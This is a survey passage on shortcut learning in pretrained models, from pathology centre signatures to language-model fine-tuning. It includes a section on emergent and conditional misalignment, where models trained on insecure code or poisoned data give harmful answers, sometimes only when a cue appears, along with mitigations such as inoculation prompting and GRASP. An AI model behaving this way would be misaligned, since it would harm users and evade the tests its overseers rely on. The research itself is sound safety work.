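Pathology models can learn a hospital's signature even though no part of pretraining requires them to identify the hospital. Many of these models learn by matching different views of the same patch, and all those views share the same stain and scanner. The signature therefore helps to tell one patch's views from another's, much as the artificial watermark helped SimCLR. Grisi and colleagues argue more generally that training without labels rewards any recurring structure in the data, whether biological or technical.

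A representation may also keep the signature when training does not reward it. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet, so a trained network may retain colour simply because training did not remove it. As a control, Grisi and colleagues tested DINOv2-B, which had learned from natural images instead of slides. Its features identified the hospital with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 91.3–100% for the pathology models, so general visual features are enough to reveal the hospital.

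The control identified tumours with 91.9% accuracy, while the pathology models reached 92.6–98.8%, which suggests that pathology pretraining generally helps models represent both the disease and the hospital more clearly. In 11 of the 20 pathology models, the median margin was lower than in the control. Separating the possible causes would require training the same model twice, once with the staining differences and once without them.

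### When a readable hospital becomes a shortcut

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether later classifiers use the signature. They froze six pathology models and trained whole-slide classifiers on data from two centres at a time, controlling how strongly diagnosis was linked to centre. They measured this link with Cramér's V, which is 0 for independence and 1 for a perfect link. With equal class and centre sizes, V = 0.5 means that 75% of malignant slides come from one centre and 75% of benign slides from the other. They kept the number of training slides constant and used test slides in which diagnosis and centre were not linked.

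In most combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell substantially as V rose. Two models pretrained on both images and text, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on breast cancer even at high V. The researchers also tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes each centre's typical shift and scale from the features. It lowered their summary score, which combines accuracy and robustness, in 34 of 48 combinations. One likely reason is that when diagnosis and centre are correlated, removing the centre's effect also removes part of the disease signal.

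Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on similarly skewed data and found that models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 on familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. An audit of the frozen representation can indicate which models carry more risk before anyone adapts them. But it requires a known list of centres and can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has labelled.

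These tests deliberately create the link between hospital and disease, and less extreme conditions can give milder results. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. It calls the robustness of several pathology models encouraging, particularly when the later training data included a few slides with varied staining. This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's finding that a modest change to the fine-tuning data can counteract an inherited bias. Developers can also fine-tune the pathology models themselves for robustness, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) does with ten models.

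*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) finds that when researchers rescan the same slides on another machine, AUC stays largely stable but the predicted probabilities shift. The model still ranks the suspicious cells in roughly the same order, but a laboratory that flags everything above a fixed probability would detect a different share of them after switching scanners.

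#### Nine slides from one hospital

A model's features can reveal which slide an image came from, not only which hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on prostate biopsies from nine patients at one institution, with one slide per patient. The task was to tell benign tissue from different Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look and influence treatment. Accuracy was 72–80% when training and test patches came from the same slide, but 47–60% when the test slide was new. The models' features identified the slide with 81–90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

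Differences between slides in their mix of patterns could alone account for about 9 of the 20–27 points in this gap. By the published counts, always guessing a slide's own most common pattern would be right 55% of the time on average, compared with 46% on a new slide for always guessing the most common pattern overall. Neighbouring patches may also belong to the same tumour and resemble each other for biological reasons.

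The benchmark also shows that a readable signature need not make a model worse. HistoEncoder, which had trained on prostate tissue, identified slides most accurately and also performed best on new slides. Virchow2, which ranked first of the ten models on de Jong and colleagues' robustness index, tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides, at 47.2%. These rankings are uncertain because they are based on only nine slides, but they are a reason not to choose a model by its robustness score alone.

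### Small networks against large genomic models

Pathology models keep a feature that the later task doesn't want. Other audits ask whether pretrained models lack features that the later task needs. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, compared large pretrained models of DNA with small convolutional networks that learned only from the labelled data for each task. Their method, DASHA, adjusts the size and spacing of a network's filters to the task before training it. The table shows average scores on 18 tasks, such as predicting which stretches of DNA regulate genes:

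| Model | Parameters | DNA letters in pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASHA | up to 10.5 million | none | 0.761 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9 million | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| NT-Multispecies | 500 million | 174 billion | 0.700 |
| Wide ResNet, standard filters | 2.0 million | none | 0.694 |
| NT-1000G | 500 million | 20.5 trillion | 0.625 |

Yang and colleagues take DASHA's lead over the best pretrained model as evidence that pretrained models learn some of the necessary features and miss others, as in their four-point counterexample. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the lead may come from fitting the architecture to each task. Tuning the filters raised the score of small networks by 0.067 over the standard Wide ResNet, almost twice DASHA's lead. The lead also came largely from one group of tasks, which concern chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA.

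Pretraining should help most when labels are scarce, and two pretrained DNA models did better than DASHA with only 20% of the labelled data. A model may also lack a feature because nothing in pretraining required it, rather than because the model learned a competing feature instead. The two NT models in the table are the same size, but the one trained on many species scored higher with less than a hundredth of the data. Human genomes are nearly identical, so more of them may add little.

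Xu and colleagues found similar results in two other fields. On satellite images, DASHA came within one point of the best pretrained model. In forecasting, a linear model with 513 parameters had an average error of 0.551, compared with 0.538 for the best pretrained model. These results show that large-scale pretraining brought little benefit on these benchmarks. Showing that the models lacked a particular feature would require looking for it inside them.

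### Lower pretraining loss, worse transfer

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) followed models during pretraining, which can show when transfer gets worse. The models learned to predict hidden parts of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers tested saved versions of the models on 23 tasks, including sleep staging and recognizing imagined movements.

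Atom-L's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 over the last 20 of its 50 passes through the data, while its average accuracy after full fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. In a smaller model trained on more data, the loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949 over the last 40 passes, while linear probe accuracy fell from 52.98% to 51.71%.

One would expect this if late pretraining replaced useful features with ones that serve only the pretraining task, but there are other explanations. The reported loss is a training loss, so part of its fall could reflect memorisation after many passes over the data. The researchers suggest that a model of a given size can benefit from only so much data. Their smallest model did better after pretraining on 20% of the largest collection than on all of it (56.35% against 55.34%). But the larger collection also meant more training steps, so the difference could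 come from the amount of data, the length of training, or both. They also picked Atom-L's earlier version because it had the highest fine-tuned score, which probably exaggerates the later decline.

How a probe reads a representation also affects what information seems to be missing from it. The simplest method is to average the features over all electrodes and time points. Keeping the features separate raised mean probe accuracy across 26 models from 44.74% to 49.61%, so averaging had hidden information that the representations still contained.

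From the earlier version of Atom-L to the later one, probe accuracy fell by 0.56 points and fine-tuned accuracy fell by 1.98 points. Losing features or making them less readable would not obviously hurt fine-tuning more than probing, so the later version may instead have become harder to fine-tune. The two tests also often disagree about which model is better. Switching from linear probes to full fine-tuning reversed the order in 80 of 325 pairs of pretrained EEG models.

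## Studies of language models

Language models learn by predicting text, either the next token or, in models such as BERT and RoBERTa, hidden tokens. Learning any regularity that makes one token more likely than another lowers the loss. Almost every property of a text helps predict some of its words, including its spelling, grammar, subject matter, the author's politics and the conventions of the website it came from. Pretraining therefore gives a language model less reason to discard features than an image network trained to distinguish cats from dogs, which can ignore scenery unrelated to the animal. Next-token prediction also leaves less room for crude shortcuts such as the position and document-identity cues in Moon and colleagues' contrastive task.

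Predicting which features the model will rely on later is harder. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to recognise complaints, and every complaint among its 2,000 example letters happens to be formal. The model can probably detect both complaints and formality, and the letters don't show which one the company means.

### Learning which features matter

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen reported in 2019 that after fine-tuning on a large set of sentence pairs, BERT treated "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge", because the two sentences contain the same words. In the fine-tuning data, 90% of the pairs with such overlap had the label "entailment". BERT relied on word overlap even though a more reliable feature was available, since other researchers had decoded who did what to whom from its representations with more than 90% accuracy.

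Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much pretraining a model needs before it favours grammar over surface features in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the released RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

They then fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", while negative sentences had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other. A score of 1 meant that a model always classified sentences by the grammatical feature, and −1 that it always used the surface feature. The training sentences support both features equally,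 but most uses of a language model depend on grammar.

Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for grammar, and even it often chose the surface feature. The other models mostly went by the surface. The researchers also replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with exceptions that supported only the grammatical rule:

| Words in pretraining | Exceptions needed before grammar prevailed |
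|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already part of the way there with none |

The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length without any exceptions, but they strongly favoured capitalisation, such as title case.

In control tasks with only one feature to learn, nearly all the models did well, except that those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two grammatical features poorly. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammar early and learn to prefer it much later. However, the controls fine-tuned the models on thousands of labelled sentences, so they don't establish that a probe could have read the feature before fine-tuning. The evidence for the jump between 1 billion and 30 billion words also comes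 from a single model, which was pretrained on news and web pages as well as the books and encyclopedia articles used for the others.

### Extractability and evidence

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that when both features are available, whether a fine-tuned model uses the shortcut or the core feature depends on how easily it can extract each one after pretraining and how often the fine-tuning data contain the shortcut without the core feature.

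They measured extractability as a description length, as Marty and colleagues later did in their compression account. A classifier learns from growing portions of labelled data, and the description length is the total number of bits needed to transmit the labels of each new portion. A feature that the model learns from a few examples takes few bits. Dividing the bits for the shortcut by the bits for the core feature gives a ratio above 1 when the core feature is easier to extract.

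The main test used released language models and 20 pairs of features in English sentences generated from simple grammars. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 2,000 sentences and raised the share of exceptions from zero to 50%. They recorded the smallest share at which a model classified new sentences almost perfectly.

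The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer exceptions to the shortcut the models needed before they relied on the core feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. This fits the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which a model needs fewer exceptions to learn an easier core rule instead of the shortcut. When the core feature was the easier of the two, models could rely on it even if the shortcut was never wrong in training. For RoBERTa, the extractability of the shortcut alone gave a correlation of −0.73, so the extractability of the core feature mattered less.

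These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues point out that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. They also let all the weights change when measuring extractability, so their measure is closer to the speed of fine-tuning than to decodability by a linear probe. That makes it less surprising that the measure predicts the outcome of fine-tuning.

Extractability may also explain part of Warstadt and colleagues' result. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applied a description-length probe to RoBERTa models with different amounts of pretraining. On many tasks, though not all, the part of the description taken up by the probe began to shrink once there was enough pretraining data, which suggests that the features had become easier to use.

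Later work extended the finding beyond labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency in models that learn from rewards. It also cites evidence of such preferences in models that learn only from examples in a prompt, where GPT-3 tended to treat numerical labels as marking sentiment instead of topic.

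### When grammar is the shortcut

Warstadt and colleagues wanted models to use grammar, but grammar can also be a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions use one template much more often than other questions do, a model can learn to recognise the subject from the template. In their illustration, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same template.

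To create such a link deliberately, the researchers took pairs of names from a database of facts derived from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a film and its genre. They used a different template for each kind of relation, worded so that it did not reveal the relation. For countries, for example, they wrote only that the first name was generally understood to have a fundamental association with the second. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, a family of models whose training data are public, on 21,606 examples covering 10,225 subjects.

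They then tested the models with each relation's own template and with one from another subject area. They also replaced key words with antonyms, or with random words of the same part of speech:

| OLMo-2 Instruct | Own template | Other area's template | Own template, antonyms | Other area's template, antonyms | Own template, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% | 41% | 24% |
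| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 49% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 56% | 13% |

Changing the template cut accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points, and larger models did no better. Replacing words with their opposites barely affected accuracy as long as the template was familiar. Replacing them with random words lowered accuracy even though the sequence of parts of speech stayed the same, so the models were not relying on that sequence alone. They seem to have relied on a combination of the template and fluent wording.

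The neutral wording also makes the result hard to interpret. A film has a genre, a director and a country of origin, and only the template indicates which of these the question is about. Giving the genre in response to a genre template is therefore a reasonable guess, and some of the fall would occur in any model that had learned the training set well.

The second test used models that Shaib and colleagues had not trained on this set. FlanV2, a collection of training data for following instructions, fits examples from existing datasets into fixed templates. The researchers could not see which template had gone with which example, so they called a template familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms. On sentiment classification, accuracy was lower with unfamiliar templates for three of the four models:

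| Model | Familiar template | Unfamiliar template |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% |

Part of the gap comes from the method itself, because a model that fails on a question's exact wording will often fail again after a synonym replaces one word, whether or not it links templates to subject areas. Many of the scores are also close to multiples of one-sixth, one-eighth or one-ninth, so they may rest on a few prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these datasets. They did not test reasoning models. They also found that links between syntax and subject area can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

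### Does fine-tuning remove what pretraining taught?

Many of these facts were probably in OLMo-2's pretraining data, so a wrong answer after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean that the model had lost the knowledge. Jain and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning removes abilities, using transformers small enough to analyze in detail. They found that a probe could still detect abilities that seemed lost, and they showed how fine-tuning had hidden them.

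In the main experiment of one study, a model learned to count how often the letters a, b and c occurred in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly one more time than a, so the model could use the shortcut of counting a and adding one.

Whether the model used the shortcut depended on pretraining. If counting b had made up only 0.1% of the pretraining examples of this task, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. If it had made up 10% or more, the model learned to count b, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings. Lovering and colleagues had found only a correlation, but Jain and colleagues changed the pretraining and saw the model's preference change, which is direct evidence of the effect.

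In the models that took the shortcut, fine-tuning had added only a small change, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a and made them worse at counting b.

The models were then trained to count a again. Models that had often practised counting b in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had learned to count only b in pretraining.

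A test on children's stories gave a similar picture. The researchers pretrained a model to write stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned it in several ways to stop writing twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist when they trained it to write twists again:

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
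| Twists in pretraining, then suppressed | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

This comparison is fair because both models started at the same rate. One other suppressed model also started at 12%, but the other four still wrote twists in 31–69% of their stories before retraining. The percentages move in steps of about six points, which suggests each comes from a small sample. Even so, the early lead is large, and it disappears by 3,000 steps.

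The findings apply to fine-tuning at a learning rate 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. Masarczyk and colleagues found extensive damage when they trained image networks for much longer at the original settings. Old behaviour will therefore probably remain available after brief fine-tuning, including behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to remove.

### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

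Fine-tuning can also teach a model more than the developer intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Later studies found it after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data.

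The task required only insecure code, so the broad behaviour looks like a feature the model learned without needing it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues developed this idea in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (May 2026). They argue that the examples share both a task, writing insecure code, and a persona, someone who hides flaws on purpose. Whoever designs such a dataset chooses both, so the two always occur together, even though most people who write flawed code have no such intention.

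They describe the model's answers as a mixture over personas. For a prompt x and an answer y,

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x),

where p is a persona. Suppose a malicious persona would answer a question about boredom harmfully half the time, and other personas never would. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona from 0.1% to 20%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 10%, although no training example concerned boredom.

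#### Why a surprising persona draws a large gradient

The loss on each example is the loss from predicting the task plus the loss from predicting the persona given the task. A pretrained model already writes code fairly well, so the task term produces moderate gradients. The model assigns a low probability to a programmer being malicious, and safety training lowers that probability further, so the persona term produces large gradients.

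In the simplest version, the model gives each persona a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient that raises the score of the right persona, p, is then 1 − P(p | x). It is 0.999 when that persona has probability 0.001, and 0.1 when it has probability 0.9. The same factor causes gradient starvation.

Betley and colleagues had run a control that fits this account. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for educational purposes. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the code alone was not enough to cause the effect. In the terms of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, the model was now learning to answer like a teacher, which does no harm elsewhere.

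The account is weaker at explaining why the change spreads. The equation allows the persona to depend on the prompt, so a model could become malicious when it writes code but not otherwise. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues state that fine-tuning shifts the persona for every prompt, but this does not follow from the equation.

#### Blocking the persona's direction

They also propose a method, GRASP, which does not need anyone to name the persona in advance. It applies to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable change to each of the model's frozen weight matrices:

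1. Fine-tune in the ordinary way and save the change ΔW to each matrix.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each ΔW and keep the strongest pair of output and input directions, u and v.
3. Start again from the pretrained model, and at every step replace the gradient g with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ, which removes the part along that pair.

Like GRASP, Yunis's method for image networks blocks the strongest directions of an earlier network. Yunis also removed those directions from the weights, while GRASP leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. A model trained with GRASP can therefore still use the persona as much as it did before, but cannot easily learn to use it more.

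The method relies on three assumptions: the persona pushes every example in the same direction, the task spreads over many directions, and the persona's push is much stronger. If the persona is α times as strong as the average task gradient and the task spreads evenly over r directions, the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least 1 − 2/(α√r), apart from noise that shrinks with more data. For α = 5 and r = 25, this lower bound is 0.92.

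| Fine-tuning data and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: misaligned answers, incoherent ones included | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: success at the coding task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice: misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Right-leaning financial posts: right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |

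The last test used real Reddit posts. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. The fall from 59.1% to zero is less impressive than it looks because most of those answers were incoherent.

Suppressing the behaviour by blocking a direction does not prove that the direction represents a persona. If the task were simple, the task's gradient could dominate, and the method would block what the developer wanted the model to learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the directions before deciding whether to remove them.

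### Inoculation prompting

If surprise drives the effect, making the unwanted behaviour less surprising should reduce it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had already tried this. They added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, that asked for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning. They then left it out when they tested the model. (Warstadt and colleagues also use the word inoculation, but for exceptions added to the training data.)

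In a simple demonstration, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction in the training examples, the model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

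The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training data misbehaved far less on general questions than models trained without it, though they still wrote insecure code.

Two further experiments support the explanation. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo that left out the errors did not. The researchers also taught a smaller model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt gave it a certain name. That name alone worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A second name, linked to capital letters, worked less well, for unclear reasons.

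Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with harmless answers about unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This result is hard to explain with a persona that hides flaws on purpose. The prompt about malice reduced the misalignment here too. They suggest that the model still associates such answers with bad intent. That would reconcile the result with the persona explanation, but it is hard to check independently.

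### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Tan and colleagues noticed that inoculated models could still misbehave under certain system prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that this is common. A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations left a similar weakness.

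The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another test, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about boredom on a fishing trip and to none about boredom on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control dataset was also misaligned when the test prompts contained cues from the training requests. The educational framing limited where the misalignment appeared but did not prevent the model from learning it. Inoculation prompts had a similar effect, and even prompts that resembled them in form but had the opposite meaning could trigger misalignment. Misalignment was less frequent, but still present, when the model was trained on its own answers or on answers that included reasoning.

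These results support a version of the persona account in which personas depend on context. They also mean that standard questions cannot show that a method has removed the behaviour. GRASP's score of zero on insecure code came from such questions.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to limit the behaviour to prompts containing a newly invented token, which was introduced at an earlier stage of training. Every related cue the researchers tested still raised misalignment. Negating the prompt, or replacing the token with an English synonym, often brought out the behaviour too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that bring the behaviour back more strongly tend to produce internal representations closer to those of the inoculation prompt.

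### Rival explanations

Similarity may explain much of the original effect as well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the behaviour spreads to prompts the model already represented as similar to the training data. They measured how far 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully each lay from the average training prompt in the representation before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models and had another model rate how harmful the answers were.

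Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which by itself leaves more room for a harmful answer.

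Format also affected misalignment. Rewriting bad medical advice as code with the same content reduced it, as did rewriting insecure code as advice. The average reduction across all conversions was 52.5%. Distance from the test questions can explain the first result, since most of them look more like requests for advice than like code, but it does not obviously explain the second.

Li and colleagues also tested whether all these models share one direction for misalignment, as earlier work had suggested. In Olmo-3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its harmfulness did not depend on distance. These results are good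 evidence against a single evil persona that fine-tuning switches on everywhere, but weaker evidence against personas that depend on context. GRASP does not need a shared direction, because it finds a new one for each dataset.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's representations from before fine-tuning predict how misaligned each answer will be afterwards. This held even for representations from the pretrained model, before it had learned to follow instructions, so part of the pattern of misalignment comes from pretraining.

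Another explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. "Give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give harmful answers only when completing Python code", and both fit the training data. Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong example. Simplicity would also explain why mixing in harmless data makes the behaviour conditional, because the broad rule would mispredict the harmless examples.

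These explanations overlap, and few experiments compare them directly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the cause as contested, partly because researchers have used different models, tests and training methods. It compares each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning on eight kinds of misbehaviour, and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart. This separates newly acquired behaviour from existing behaviour and from a general loss of ability.

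## Trials of ways to keep or recover features

A network that relies on a shortcut may have learned the core feature but given it too little weight, lost the feature during fine-tuning, or never learned it. Each remedy suits one of these cases, so whether it works is also evidence of which case applies.

### Retraining only the last layer

The cheapest remedy assumes that the feature is still in the representation. Kirichenko and colleagues, whose waterbird networks could recognise birds on grey backgrounds, built a method on that finding:

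1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data, shortcut included.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and keep equal numbers from each group, such as waterbirds on land.
4. Train a new last layer on them, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Repeat this with ten random selections and average the weights.

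The method works less well when the examples in step 3 come from the training set. A likely reason is that the network has memorised the exceptions there, so they no longer show that the background is unreliable.

| Task (shortcut) | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour of celebrities (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
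| Relation between two sentences (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic online comments (mentions of religion, race or gender) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually helps.

The method of Sagawa and colleagues trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst, and needs a group label for every training example. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same four tasks. Retraining one layer did about as well on three of them, so most of the problem on those three was how the last layer weighted the features. Those features may have come from pretraining.

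Someone still has to know the shortcut and label the groups in the held-out examples. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2023 follow-up by Qiu and colleagues that avoids group labels by giving more weight to held-out examples with high loss.

Retraining only the last layer can increase a network's reliance on shape much less than training the whole network does. When shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies 21.4% of images by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with the original textures removed, which raised this to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reaches 81.4%. The difference is much smaller if the training data also includes ordinary images, where texture is still useful. In that case, last-layer retraining gives 30.6% and training the whole network gives 34.7%.

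### The gap on joined images

Kirichenko and colleagues also joined images, placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of clothing or a vehicle. The digit matched the label in 99% of the training images. With a new last layer, the network distinguished coats from dresses with 94% accuracy, compared with a reference accuracy of 97%, and cars from trucks with 81%, compared with 90%.

Yang and colleagues use as their reference a network trained on data in which the digit is unrelated to the label. They attribute the 3- and 9-point shortfalls to core features that the digit kept the network from learning and that a linear probe cannot recover.

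Kirichenko and colleagues, however, trained and tested the reference network on pictures whose digit half was black, and they call its accuracy an upper bound. All its weights could adapt to the clothing or vehicles, with no digit to ignore. The probe had to ignore the digit and could adjust only one layer, using a separate balanced set. Its accuracy might therefore fall short of the reference even if the probed network had learned every core feature that balanced training would have taught it. A fairer reference would be a network trained on joined images whose digits are unrelated to the clothing or vehicles, with its last layer then retrained on the same balanced set.

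Some features were probably missing or weak. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the probe still identified clothing well but did much worse on vehicles, which are harder to learn. This fits the theories in which a core feature receives less signal as exceptions become rarer. The 3 and 9 points therefore probably reflect both weaker learning and the probe's handicap, whose contributions cannot be separated using the two accuracies alone.

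### Features that fine-tuning distorts

Fine-tuning the whole network can damage even features that it learned well in pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues trace the damage to the new last layer, which usually starts from random or zero weights.

An invented example shows how this happens. The pretrained layer computes h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and a new last layer multiplies h by v. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the probe's training data, x₂ is always 0. A linear probe learns v = 1, which gives the right answer for every input, even when x₂ is not 0.

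In full fine-tuning, v starts at 0 and b₁ changes along with it, while b₂ receives no gradient. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training ends when v·b₁ = 1. This gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The network is right on all of Bob's data but outputs 0.79x₂ where it should output x₂, an error of 21%. If Bob trains the last layer first, v is already 1 when he unfreezes the rest, so no error remains to change b₁.

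Here, unlike with an inherited shortcut, the untouched weight is the good one, and the damage comes from changing everything around it.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks with two layers. If the pretrained features are close enough to ideal and the new inputs contain directions missing from the training data, full fine-tuning does worse than a probe on those inputs at every moment of training. Stopping early does not help. They then tested ten changes of conditions, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings:

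| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The seven-point advantage of probes on shifted data comes mostly from three of the ten tests, in which they scored 18 to 24 points higher. The median advantage was 4.5 points. Full fine-tuning did better on two tests whose images closely resembled the training images, scoring 92.3% against 82.7% on one of them. Poor features gain more from being changed, and full fine-tuning also did better when the researchers used a weaker pretrained network, scoring 71% against 66% on unfamiliar kinds of animal.

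The measured distortion fits the theory only loosely. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. In the linear theory, the representation of an input that shared nothing with the training data would not move. Training the last layer before full fine-tuning cut both movements to about 0.001, which is stronger evidence that starting with an untrained last layer causes much of the change.

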